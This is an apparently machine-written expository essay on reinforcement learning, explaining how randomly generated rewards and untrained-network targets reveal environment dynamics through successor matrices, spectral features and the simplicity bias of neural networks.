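# Why randomly generated objectives carry information about environment structure

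## How can a random objective tell us anything?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Usually a designer picks the reward to match a task, such as points in a game or a correct answer to a question. Researchers have also tried randomly generated rewards and prediction targets, made without using any information about the task or the agent's environment, and a fair number of these have been useful. Some help agents explore, some help neural networks form good internal features, and some make agents do less incidental damage. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reported that random reward functions reduced such damage, and called this surprising because the functions were "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function".

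It is puzzling that a randomly drawn objective can help in a world it has no connection to. A corridor with three cells is enough to state the puzzle exactly and to show most of the answer.

### A corridor with three cells

The cells A, B and C are in a row. The agent's *state* is the cell it stands in, and its *actions* are to move left, move right or stay. The *environment* consists of the states, the actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Here every move succeeds unless a wall is in the way. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent collects for every time step it spends there.

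Agents usually give later rewards less weight. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward one step ahead by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected sum of these discounted rewards from each state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of γ in a similar corridor, where the only reward is 1 for leaving at one particular end. With γ = 0.9, the best move is worth 1 in the cell beside that exit, 0.9 in the middle cell and 0.81 in the far one, so each value shows how many steps away the exit is. With γ = 0, only the cell beside the exit has any value. With γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth 1, because a detour does not reduce the reward's value.

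For a fixed policy, the values satisfy v = r + γTv, where r lists the rewards and T holds the probabilities of moving between states. The solution is v = (I − γT)⁻¹r, so the values depend on the reward function only through r and on the environment only through T.

A programmer now draws a random reward between 0 and 1 for each cell and keeps it fixed, say 0.2 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.4 for C. With γ = 0.9, staying in a cell forever is worth ten times its reward. The agent's best plan is to walk to B and stay, which is worth 8.3 from A, 9 from B and 8.5 from C. Turner and colleagues call this best obtainable value the *attainable utility* of the reward function. If a wall is then built between B and C, an agent in C can no longer reach B, and its attainable utility drops from 8.5 to 4. The rewards haven't changed, and the programmer drew them without knowing about any wall. But anyone who knows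 the three rewards and measures 4 in C instead of 8.5 can conclude that the wall is there.

A table can hold values for three cells, but a video game has far too many states for that, so practitioners replace the table with a neural network, a function whose output depends on a large number of adjustable weights. They train it by *gradient descent*, which computes the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. A common rule for learning values compares the network's estimate for the current state with the reward just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. An *untrained network* is one whose weights are still at their random starting values.

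### Three things called random

The literature uses the word "random" for three different set-ups, which behave very differently.

The corridor had a *random reward function*, which is drawn once and then stays fixed while the agent learns, so B gives the agent 0.9 every time. Turner and colleagues drew an independent number for every state of their gridworlds. In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024) instead computed the reward of a state s as φ(s)·z, where φ turns the state into a list of features and z is a random vector. They tested this without a task in a 50-by-50 grid, divided by walls into four rooms connected by one-cell openings. Over 2.5 million steps, a standard agent mostly stayed around the room where it started, while the agent with random rewards spread its visits over all four rooms.

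A *random target function* is a function for a network to predict, unlike a reward function, which an agent tries to maximize. The target is usually a fixed, untrained network, called the *target network*, and a second network, the *predictor network*, learns to reproduce its outputs. Random network distillation, the method in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), rewards an agent for reaching states where the predictor still makes large errors.

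A *noise reward* is drawn afresh at each step, regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a fair coin pays 1 or 0 at each step in the corridor. The expected value is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in every cell, under every policy, with or without the wall, so nobody could find the wall from these values. For this reason, Mahankali and colleagues made their rewards depend on what the agent observes, citing earlier evidence that pure noise does not help exploration.

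Random rewards do sometimes appear to work, though. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something other than the reward.

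### What independence rules out

The *mutual information* I(X;Y) between two quantities X and Y is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. If a programmer draws an objective R without looking at the environment E, the two are independent and I(R;E) = 0. An agent may still learn about E by pursuing R.

The inference fails because nobody observes R by itself. An agent, or its designer, observes a response F(R,E), such as a value or a prediction error, and the environment had a part in producing it. By the chain rule for mutual information,

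I(R,F;E) = I(R;E) + I(F;E | R) = 0 + I(F;E | R).

The last term is the information that the response gives about the environment to someone who already knows the objective. Independence does not limit this term, which can be as large as the whole uncertainty about E.

We can calculate this information for the corridor. Suppose the wall is present with probability one half, which gives one bit of uncertainty. Let R be three independent draws, uniform between 0 and 1, and let F be the three attainable utilities at γ = 0.9. The wall changes at least one of the three utilities in 59 draws out of 60. The exceptions are draws in which A has the highest reward, C has at least nine-tenths as much, and B is low enough that an agent in C would do no better by going to A. So I(F;E | R) is 59/60 of a bit, while I(R;E) is zero. With γ = 0, each utility is the cell's own reward, so F equals R and I(F;E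 | R) is zero. It is also zero for the coin-flip reward.

The same result holds on a larger scale. Suppose someone picks fifty points at random in an unfamiliar city and measures the travel times between them. The addresses carry no information about the roads and serve only to spread the measurements around the city. Some pairs half a kilometre apart turn out to take three minutes to travel between, while others at the same distance take thirty, and the slow pairs all lie on opposite sides of one line. That line is a river, and there is a bridge where a crossing is quick.

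A list of travel times without the addresses would be almost useless for drawing the river, which is why the formula conditions on R. For the same reason, Mahankali and colleagues, who draw a new z for every trajectory, give z to the policy and the value network as an input. An agent that could not tell which reward function was in force would see only noise.

Travel times do not show which bank anyone would prefer to live on, however many we measure. Let H stand for what people value, and suppose the programmer draws the random objective R independently of both H and the environment E. If the response F is computed from R and E, then I(F;H | R) ≤ I(E;H), so F can carry no more information about human values than the environment already does. The environment may carry some, since people arrange their surroundings to suit themselves, but the random objective adds none.

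### Where the structure comes from

If the information is not in the objective, it must come from whatever produces the response, which could be the environment's dynamics, the data distribution, or the learner. These usually act together, so the fact that a random objective helps does not by itself show that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

The wall in the corridor is part of the *dynamics*, the rules by which states lead to one another. The dynamics also shape the features that networks learn from random rewards. *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning* (2023) argues that if one set of features can accurately fit the value functions of several random rewards, those features must capture spectral information about the transition matrix. Roughly, this information describes which groups of states an agent moves among easily and where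 the bottlenecks between them lie. A theorem in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) similarly shows that a network's features depend on which random rewards it got, but are biased towards the principal components of the transition matrix.

The *distribution of the data* matters because a learner meets only some of the possible inputs. A predictor network trained to copy an untrained network makes small errors on inputs like those in its training set and tends to make larger ones elsewhere. Its errors therefore reflect what the training set contained, even though the target has nothing to do with that set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility, though, that part of the regularity in datasets comes from how people classify things and collect and collate observations, rather than from the world itself.

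The learner contributes its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others before it has seen any data. Every learner that generalises needs one, because the data alone don't favour any prediction about unseen inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Suppose the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and the learner must predict f(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the data, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer. Most people guess 0 because their own inductive bias favours f(x) = x, but the function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, in arithmetic modulo 19, fits all three observations equally well and gives 9.

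If a random target assigned an unrelated number to every input, a predictor could memorise a million of them and still be unable to predict the next. A predictor can do better when the target is an untrained network, because that network's outputs for different inputs are related and the predictor is a network with similar biases. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more broadly that one kind of model can generalise on many problems because neural networks tend to favour functions with short descriptions, and real-world data tend to have short descriptions too.

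The learner's contribution is easiest to isolate when rewards are random, because the reward itself contributes nothing. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two saved versions of one language model, from just before and just after its developers switched to more carefully selected training data. They trained both on the same stored answers to arithmetic problems, with the same coin-flip rewards, sixteen times each. When the stored answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 percentage points and the later one 13.7. The answers and rewards were identical, so the difference must lie in the models, though it is less clear what exactly that difference is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists three competing explanations for such gains and describes the question as open.

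### The no-free-lunch theorem

One famous theorem about arbitrary objectives looks like an objection to all of this. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set X of points and a finite set Y of possible costs. An objective f assigns a cost to every point, so there are |Y| to the power |X| objectives in all. A search algorithm looks at the points it has visited and the costs it found there, then picks a point it has not visited yet. After m evaluations it has a list of m costs, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, they proved that

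Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂),

where the sum runs over every possible objective. Performance is some function of d, whether that is the lowest cost found or anything else, so the average performance of all algorithms is the same. An algorithm that climbs hills finds peaks no faster, on average, than one that descends them, and neither beats picking points blindly. The proof is by induction, and its core is the count from the previous example. Among all the objectives that agree with the costs seen so far, every possible cost turns up equally often at any unvisited point, so the past has no bearing on what comes next.

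A common reply is that nobody needs to optimise all possible functions. This is a fair but limited point. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if all the objectives in a set are equally likely, algorithms have the same average performance only when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling an objective's costs among the points always gives an objective in the set. Problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to have that property. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, also stresses that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and not a belief about the world. It is used to show that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces.

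That reply doesn't work for random reward functions, because the theorem covers exactly the case where each state's reward is drawn independently and rounded to one of finitely many values. No search rule can use the rewards of A and B to predict whether C has a high reward.

Wolpert and Macready's result concerns finding good points when the objective is unknown. In the corridor, the objective is known and the wall is unknown. Their setting cannot include a wall, because an algorithm can jump from any point to any other equally easily. The environment also still affects the result after averaging over all objectives, since over all draws of the three rewards, the attainable utility of C averages 5 with the wall and about 7.1 without it.

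Wolpert and Macready also proved that responses to an unknown objective can be informative, even in the theorem's setting. Suppose each of three points x₁, x₂ and x₃ has a cost of 1, 2 or 3. One algorithm, Left, starts at x₁, then moves to x₂ if it finds a cost of 1 or 2 and to x₃ otherwise. Another, Middle, starts at x₂, then moves to x₁ if it finds a cost of 1 and to x₃ if it finds a cost of 2. If the three points have costs 1, 2 and 3 in that order, Left collects 1 and 2, and Middle collects 2 and 3. No objective makes Left collect 2 and 3 while Middle collects 1 and 2. So an observer who knows both rules and receives the two pairs of costs without labels can tell which algorithm produced which pair without knowing the objective.

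## How do an environment's dynamics shape the value of a random reward?

A wall is an extreme case because it makes some cells unreachable. In most environments an agent can eventually get almost anywhere, but it stays in some regions for a long time and rarely moves between others. This also shapes the value of a random reward, and if the agent's policy is fixed, we can calculate the effect exactly with linear algebra.

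### One matrix for every reward

Let P hold the probabilities of moving between states under the fixed policy (the matrix T of the corridor). An agent that starts in state s collects r(s) at once, (Pr)(s) on average one step later, (P²r)(s) on average the step after that, and so on. With discounting, these add up to the solution already given for the corridor:

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I − γP)⁻¹r = Ψr.

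Each entry of the *successor matrix* Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to a state s′ by an agent starting in s, with a visit t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ. Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) because the agent is in exactly one state at each step. Peter Dayan introduced the idea in 1993.

The reward does not appear in Ψ. *CrossBFM* (2026), a paper on controlling humanoid robots, describes this as separating "how the policy moves" from "how much reward the policy gains". Given Ψ, a single multiplication gives the values of any new reward function, random or otherwise.

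Anyone who knows the rewards can also calculate the dynamics from the values. Suppose an environment has n states, and a programmer draws n random reward functions, makes them the columns of a matrix R, and measures their values, ΨR. If the draws are independent and continuous, R has an inverse with probability one. Multiplying ΨR by R⁻¹ gives Ψ, and then P = (I − Ψ⁻¹)/γ. So n random rewards are enough to work out every transition probability under the policy, and carefully designed rewards could do no better.

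However, P describes the policy as well as the environment. If the policy never takes the agent through a certain door, P is the same as if the door were a wall, so every reward function gives the same values in both cases.

### Slow patterns get stretched

Now suppose the rewards in different states are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that E[rrᵀ] is the identity matrix I. The covariance of the values is then

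Cov(V) = E[Ψr(Ψr)ᵀ] = Ψ E[rrᵀ] Ψᵀ = ΨΨᵀ.

The rewards in two different states are independent, but the values of those states are generally correlated, and that correlation can only come from Ψ. Changing the mean of the rewards to μ would just add μ/(1 − γ) to the value of every state, and changing their variance would just rescale the covariance matrix.

The covariance is easiest to understand when P is *symmetric*, meaning that a move from s to s′ is as likely as a move from s′ to s. A symmetric P has a full set of perpendicular *eigenvectors*, which are patterns u across the states that one step of the dynamics only rescales. That is, Pu = λu, where the *eigenvalue* λ lies between −1 and 1. After t steps, the pattern has been multiplied by λᵗ. A pattern with λ near 0 almost vanishes after one step, while one with λ near 1 fades slowly, because an agent that starts where u is high will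 still be in such places many steps later.

Adding up what is left of the pattern at each step gives

Ψu = u + γλu + γ²λ²u + … = u/(1 − γλ).

The random reward has a variance of 1 along every eigenvector of the transition matrix, and its value function has a variance of 1/(1 − γλ)², where γ is the discount factor and λ is the eigenvalue. The value function's variance is largest for the patterns that decay most slowly under the environment's dynamics, which have λ closest to 1.

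*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) builds an agent on the factor 1/(1 − γλ). The title comes from a proposal in neuroscience that place cells in the hippocampus encode the successor matrix and grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex correspond to its eigenvectors.

### Two rooms with two states each

Let L1 and L2 be the two states of a left-hand room, and R1 and R2 those of a right-hand room. At each step, the agent lands on either state of its current room with equal chance (probability 0.475 each). With the remaining probability of 0.05 it crosses to the matching state next door, from L1 to R1 or from L2 to R2, or back. This P is symmetric, and symmetry gives its four eigenvectors without any calculation:

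| Pattern across L1, L2, R1, R2 | λ | 1/(1 − γλ) at γ = 0.9 | Variance at γ = 0.9 | Variance at γ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| + + + + (the constant) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| + + − − (left against right) | 0.9 | 5.26 | 27.7 | 1 |
| + − + − | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1 |
| + − − + | −0.05 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1 |

The constant pattern measures whether a draw's values are high overall, which gives no information about where the states are. Without it, the difference between the rooms accounts for 27.7 of the remaining 29.7 units of variance, or 93%, compared with one third in the raw reward. The values of L1 and L2 have a correlation of 0.97, while either one has a correlation of 0.56 with a state in the other room. Someone who saw only a table of these correlations could sort the four states into rooms.

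A single draw usually shows the same thing. Suppose the rewards for L1, L2, R1 and R2 are 1.2, −0.4, −0.9 and 0.3. Each room has one positive and one negative reward, so you couldn't tell from the rewards that L1 and L2 share a room. Starting from L1, the agent can expect 4.32 discounted visits to L1, 3.31 to L2, 1.21 to R1 and 1.16 to R2. Multiplying each count by that state's reward and adding the results gives L1 a value of 3.1. The values of L2, R1 and R2 are 1.6, −1.9 and −0.8, so both states on the left have positive values and both on the right have negative values.

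These results depend on the discount factor. With γ = 0, Ψ is the identity matrix, so the values are the rewards, and every correlation between states is zero. The difference between rooms accounts for 62% of the non-constant variance with γ = 0.5 and 98% with γ = 0.99. But with γ = 0.99, the constant has a variance of 10,000, and the correlation between states in different rooms rises to 0.98. The room pattern is then a small part of the total variance, and a learner that makes errors in proportion to the total could easily miss it.

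When P is symmetric, an observer can estimate it without seeing the individual rewards. The covariance of the values is then Ψ², and Ψ is its only positive-definite square root. The observer could estimate the covariance from the values of many random rewards, take the root and solve for P. This requires knowing γ, the distribution of the rewards and which state each value belongs to.

Random rewards in larger environments are rarely independent from state to state. If the reward is φ(s)·z, as in the experiments of Mahankali and colleagues, and z has independent unit-variance entries, the rewards have covariance Σ = ΦΦᵀ, where Φ has one row of features per state. The values then have covariance ΨΣΨᵀ. Textbooks such as Murphy's call the product ΨΦ successor features. A pattern in the values may now come from Φ rather than the dynamics. If the two rooms had different coloured wallpaper and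 the features encoded colour, states in the same room would get similar rewards, and their values would correlate even at γ = 0. Comparing the values with the raw rewards is therefore a sensible check before attributing a pattern to the dynamics.

### Features trained on many random rewards

The last layer of a value network usually computes V(s) = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a list of features and w is a list of weights. To predict values for many reward functions at once, a network can share one set of features and give each reward function its own weights. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) derives the features that result when the reward functions are random.

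They considered M random reward functions r₁, …, r_M with mean zero and covariance Σ, and drew a weight vector w_m for each from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/M. The features then change by the common rule for learning values described earlier, which is called *temporal-difference learning*. In continuous time this is

dΦ/dt = Σ_m (r_m + γPΦw_m − Φw_m) w_mᵀ,

where Σ_m is a sum over the reward functions and the bracket is the gap between the target and the current estimate. As M grows, two sums in this equation simplify. By the law of large numbers, the sum of w_m w_mᵀ approaches the identity matrix. By the central limit theorem, the sum of r_m w_mᵀ approaches a random matrix Z, whose columns are independent Gaussian reward functions with covariance Σ. What remains is

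dΦ/dt = Z − (I − γP)Φ,

and this comes to rest at Φ = ΨZ. Every column of ΨZ is a random reward function multiplied by Ψ, so each learned feature is itself the value function of a random reward, with covariance ΨΣΨᵀ. In the two rooms, with Σ = I, a feature would on average have 77% of its squared length in the constant pattern, 21% in the difference between rooms and less than 2% in the other two patterns together. A network with room for two features would usually end up with something close to "how good is everything" and "which room is this".

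Each new draw of rewards and weights gives a new Z, so the features span a somewhat different subspace each time, and the theorem does not pick out one particular set. The matrix ΨΣΨᵀ determines the distribution of the features, which tend to align with the matrix's leading eigenvectors.

Lyle and Rowland also proved that if an agent can keep only K features and will later face an unknown reward function whose entries are independent standard Gaussians, the K leading eigenvectors of ΨΨᵀ minimise the expected squared error of its value estimates. In the two-room example, two such features would miss only 1.6% of the expected squared value.

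With no reward, the features in the same set-up shrink to zero, which is a danger in environments where real rewards are rare. Random rewards prevent this. Because ΨZ isn't zero, the features don't vanish before the agent finds a real reward.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that there are infinitely many reward functions, the policy stays fixed, and the weights keep their random starting values throughout training. It also assumes that the features are *tabular*, meaning that each state has its own row in Φ, which can change without affecting the others. This is never true of a neural network. Finally, it assumes that the updates are exact averages that treat every state equally, while a real agent learns from a noisy sample of the states it visits.

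The theory assumes that the weights are fixed, and this assumption clearly affects the features. Lyle and Rowland simulated a gridworld of 105 cells in four rooms, with ten features and an ensemble of predictors for a reward that was zero everywhere. With 20 or 200 predictors and fixed weights, the features took on smooth patterns that changed slowly from cell to cell, as the theory predicts. When the weights could also train, a feature first resembled a smooth pattern but later turned into the pattern with the most negative eigenvalue, which is not smooth at all. The simulation had no random rewards, so it does not show that features trained on them would lose their smoothness in the same way.

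Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos removed the assumption in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*. In their model, the weights adjust much faster than the features, so the weights are always the best fit for the current features. The features can then rotate but cannot shrink or merge. They proved that for symmetric P and a large number of random rewards, Tr(ΦᵀΨΦ) never falls during training. When the features are perpendicular and have unit length, this quantity is largest at the slowest eigenvectors, so training moves towards them, though it might stop at another set of eigenvectors on the way.

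Good features don't require infinitely many rewards. Tang and Munos generated 100 random environments with 30 states, mostly with asymmetric P, and trained two features on one, two, four or eight random rewards. More rewards gave better features, and with eight the median score was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is the maximum for a symmetric P.

### Which random rewards recover the structure?

An agent can also learn values by *Monte Carlo* training. It follows the policy for a long time, adds up the discounted rewards it collected, and fits its estimate to that total. Temporal-difference training replaces the later rewards in that total with the agent's current estimate of the next state's value. For a single value function in a table, both methods end at V = Ψr, though their estimates differ during training.

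Under Monte Carlo training, every part of the error decays at the same rate, e^(−t) in Lyle and Rowland's continuous-time model. Under temporal-difference training, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ decays as e^(−(1 − γλ)t). In the two rooms, 39% of the error along the difference between rooms remains at t = 5, compared with less than 1% of the error along the pattern + − + −. So even when the reward is zero, a partly trained table of values reflects the division into rooms, because of what remains of its random starting values. Monte Carlo training doesn't have this effect, because it moves the estimates in a straight line towards the true values.

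When the features are learned too, Monte Carlo and temporal-difference training can also end with different features. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) proves that Monte Carlo training on a set of reward functions, written as the columns of a matrix G, finds the leading *left singular vectors* of ΨG. These are the leading eigenvectors of ΨGGᵀΨᵀ, the directions in which the values vary most. Temporal-difference training can converge only to an *invariant subspace*, a set of patterns that the dynamics turn into combinations of one another. With one indicator reward for each state, an even weighting of states and a P with real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, every such subspace of P is a fixed point of training, but all except the slowest are unstable. This does not quite prove that training always reaches the slowest.

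The two answers are the same when P is symmetric and the reward functions are perpendicular, equal in length, and at least as numerous as the states. Le Lan and colleagues confirmed this on random environments with 50 states, and found that the answers differ when P is not symmetric. P is usually asymmetric, even for an agent that moves at random, because a cell in a corner has fewer neighbours than a cell in the middle of a room.

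Temporal-difference training may never settle in an environment where the agent can move in only one direction. Le Lan and colleagues give the example of three states in a ring, where the agent always moves to the next state. Two of the transition matrix's eigenvalues are complex, and no two-dimensional real invariant subspace contains the constant vector, so a pair of features rotates forever. But averaged over random rewards, all the positions the features rotate through are equally good for later learning a value function by the same method.

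Le Lan and colleagues then tested random rewards from four distributions in the standard four-room gridworld, under a policy that took random actions 80% of the time. The distributions were a standard Gaussian, a Gaussian with each reward function rescaled to unit length, a set of reward functions perpendicular to one another, and random indicator functions, which take only the values 0 and 1. They trained five features for 500,000 steps, then measured the distance between the subspace the features spanned and the one that each training method should find in Ψ, on a scale from 0 (the same subspace) to 1.

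With Monte Carlo training, the indicator functions did worst overall. Le Lan and colleagues connect this with the fact that the indicator distribution is not *isotropic*, meaning that some directions in the space of reward functions are more likely than others. With temporal-difference training, the plain Gaussian rewards did worst, however many were used. Rescaling them to unit length helped, and the indicator functions did well for many of the numbers of rewards tried. Perpendicular rewards gave the most accurate features under both methods once there were enough of them.

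The algebra may explain why perpendicular rewards do well. Training depends on the rewards through GGᵀ. With as many perpendicular unit-length rewards as there are states, GGᵀ is exactly the identity matrix, so the result doesn't depend on which rewards were chosen. With independent Gaussian rewards, GGᵀ matches the identity only on average, and in any particular batch it differs by chance. The advantage of the indicator functions under temporal-difference training is harder to explain this way.

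The number of rewards needed depends on the environment. For Gaussian rewards and Monte Carlo training, Le Lan and colleagues derived a bound on the expected error in finding d features. The bound depends on the ratio of the (d + 1)th singular value of Ψ to the dth. For a symmetric P, these singular values are the factors 1/(1 − γλ). In the two rooms, the ratio for two features is 1.05/5.26, or about 0.2, so a few rewards should be enough to find them. At γ = 0 the singular values are all equal, so the ratio is 1 and no features stand out. In general, bringing the bound below ε takes roughly 1/ε² more reward functions than features.

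### What a fixed policy leaves out

The analysis so far assumes an agent whose behavior doesn't depend on its rewards. But most agents learn values in order to choose better actions, and a pattern that dominates the values may not help them choose. In the two rooms, for example, the constant pattern accounts for 77% of the variance but adds the same amount to every option.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, took this into account by letting the agent improve slightly on a reference policy, and asked which features would let it earn the most on average over random rewards. The best features were the same for Gaussian rewards in every state, a single random goal, and a random scattering of rewards and penalties. In deterministic environments, slow patterns are best when γ is close to 1. The fastest patterns are best when γ is close to 0, because the agent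 then compares only the immediate rewards of its available actions. The variance calculation therefore picks roughly the right features when γ is close to 1, but the wrong ones when γ is close to 0. Ollivier's results hold only for small departures from the reference policy, and it isn't clear how far they extend.

The linear argument fails when an agent can choose its whole policy, because each policy π has its own successor matrix Ψ_π, and the attainable utility of a state is the maximum of Ψ_π r over all policies. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that one policy's visits give that policy's values for any reward. The optimal values for a reward, however, require the visits of the policy that is optimal for that reward, so no single Ψ gives the optimal values for every reward.

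Suppose the agent in the two rooms can choose at each step to stay, switch to the other state in its room, or cross to the matching state next door. With the rewards 1.2, −0.4, −0.9 and 0.3, the best plan from any state is to go to L1 and stay there. The optimal values are 12, 10.4, 9.9 and 9.7. The large gap between the rooms that appeared when the agent drifted has mostly closed, because an agent that chooses its moves can cross in one step, the same as moving within a room.

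The values of a random walk can still be a good guide to action. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues have an agent compute these values and always take the best action according to them. If the only reward is a single goal and every action is deterministic, this agent reaches the goal from every state from which the random walk could. In their test maze, which has 84 free cells, it would even follow a shortest path if it had the exact values. The guarantee does not hold when there are penalties. In their example, a narrow corridor with walls of lava separates a mouse from its cheese. A random walker that enters the corridor will probably fall into the lava, so the corridor has a negative value and the mouse avoids it, even though it is the only route to the cheese. An optimal mouse would walk straight through. Random rewards normally include both good and bad states, so the guarantee does not apply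 to them.

Under a fixed policy, a random reward with mean μ has an expected value of μ/(1 − γ) in every state. Taking the maximum over policies for each reward also makes the average over all draws differ between states, which is why the wall in the corridor lowered the average attainable utility of C.

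## What structure does an untrained network already contain?

In the calculations so far, each state had its own entry in a table, so any pattern in the values had to come from the dynamics or the rewards. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so its outputs for different inputs are related before training, even though the weights are random.

### Random layers preserve distances

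The simplest random network is a single layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix A. Suppose A maps N points with d coordinates each to points with k coordinates. Every entry of A is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and variance 1/k. Each new coordinate is a random weighted sum of the old ones, and the variance of 1/k keeps a vector's squared length the same on average. Each new coordinate gives an independent estimate of that squared length, so the combined estimate becomes more reliable as k grows.

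William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that a fairly small k can work for all the points at once. In the modern form of their lemma, if k is at least a certain constant times log(N)/ε², then with high probability every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Au − Av‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖².

The number of new coordinates needed does not depend on d, the original number. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.2, about 2,700 new coordinates are enough to keep all 50 million pairwise distances within 11% of their true values, with a probability of at least 99%. Because A is drawn without looking at the points, any clusters in the result come from the data.

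Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each sum, but similar inputs still get similar results. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made use of this in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007). A *kernel* is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and kernel methods make predictions about an input from similar examples. With a million examples, scoring every pair takes about a trillion calculations. Rahimi and Recht avoided this with random features such as z(x) = √2 cos(w·x + b), where w is a random Gaussian vector and b a random angle. For two inputs x and y,

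z(x)z(y) = cos(w·(x − y)) + cos(w·(x + y) + 2b).

The term containing b averages to zero. The other term averages to exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the Gaussian kernel. With 1,000 random features, the average of the products typically differs from the kernel by 0.03 or less. The features are random, but for a given x and y, the expected product depends only on the distribution of w and b, which the programmer chooses.

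An untrained network's hidden layer is also a set of random features. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one hidden layer of these units and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. Over many draws of the weights, its outputs for two inputs separated by an angle θ have a correlation of

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

The correlation between an untrained network's outputs for two inputs is 0.985 when the inputs are 10° apart, 0.61 at 60° and 0.32 at 90°. It would be zero for a function that gave every input an unrelated number.

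### Simple functions are far more likely

When a network is small enough, researchers can count the functions that random weights produce. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports doing this for networks with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, with one digit for each combination. That makes 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

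Valle-Pérez et al. drew random weights for a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and recorded the function it computed, defined by its outputs on all 128 possible inputs. They repeated this up to ten billion times. Some functions came up again and again, although the chance of any repeat would be only about 10⁻¹⁹ if all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely. The frequencies closely followed a Zipf law, in which the function with rank r has probability 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), so the most common function has a probability of about 1%. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, but ten billion draws can only check about the first ten of these.

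An ideal measure of a function's complexity would be the length of the shortest program that prints its string, known as the *Kolmogorov complexity*, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues used *Lempel-Ziv complexity* instead, an idea from file compression. An algorithm scans the string and counts how many new patterns it has to store. A string like 010101… needs very few, while a typical sequence of coin flips needs many. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, in line with the bound

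P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, also correlated with probability. The bound comes from a general argument about maps from inputs to outputs. It doesn't prove that networks are biased, only that any strong bias must favour simple functions.

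Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that this bias exists in the *perceptron*, a network without hidden layers that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. A perceptron with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ possible input patterns. If its weights are drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same when the sign of any weight is flipped, the number of patterns for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

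An example with n = 2 and weights of sizes 3 and 1 shows why. If both weights are positive, the perceptron outputs 1 for three of the four inputs. If only the larger is positive, it outputs 1 for two inputs, and if only the smaller is positive, for one. If both are negative, it always outputs 0. The four combinations of signs are equally likely, so each count has a probability of one quarter. With n = 7, a random perceptron outputs 0 for every input once in 128 draws on average, compared with once in 2¹²⁸ for a function whose outputs are chosen by coin flips.

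Mingard and colleagues also proved that adding ReLU layers strengthens this bias towards lopsided functions, at least in infinitely wide networks. But a function can be simple without being lopsided. For example, 010101… has as many ones as zeros. Mingard and colleagues often found a further bias towards simpler functions among those with the same number of ones.

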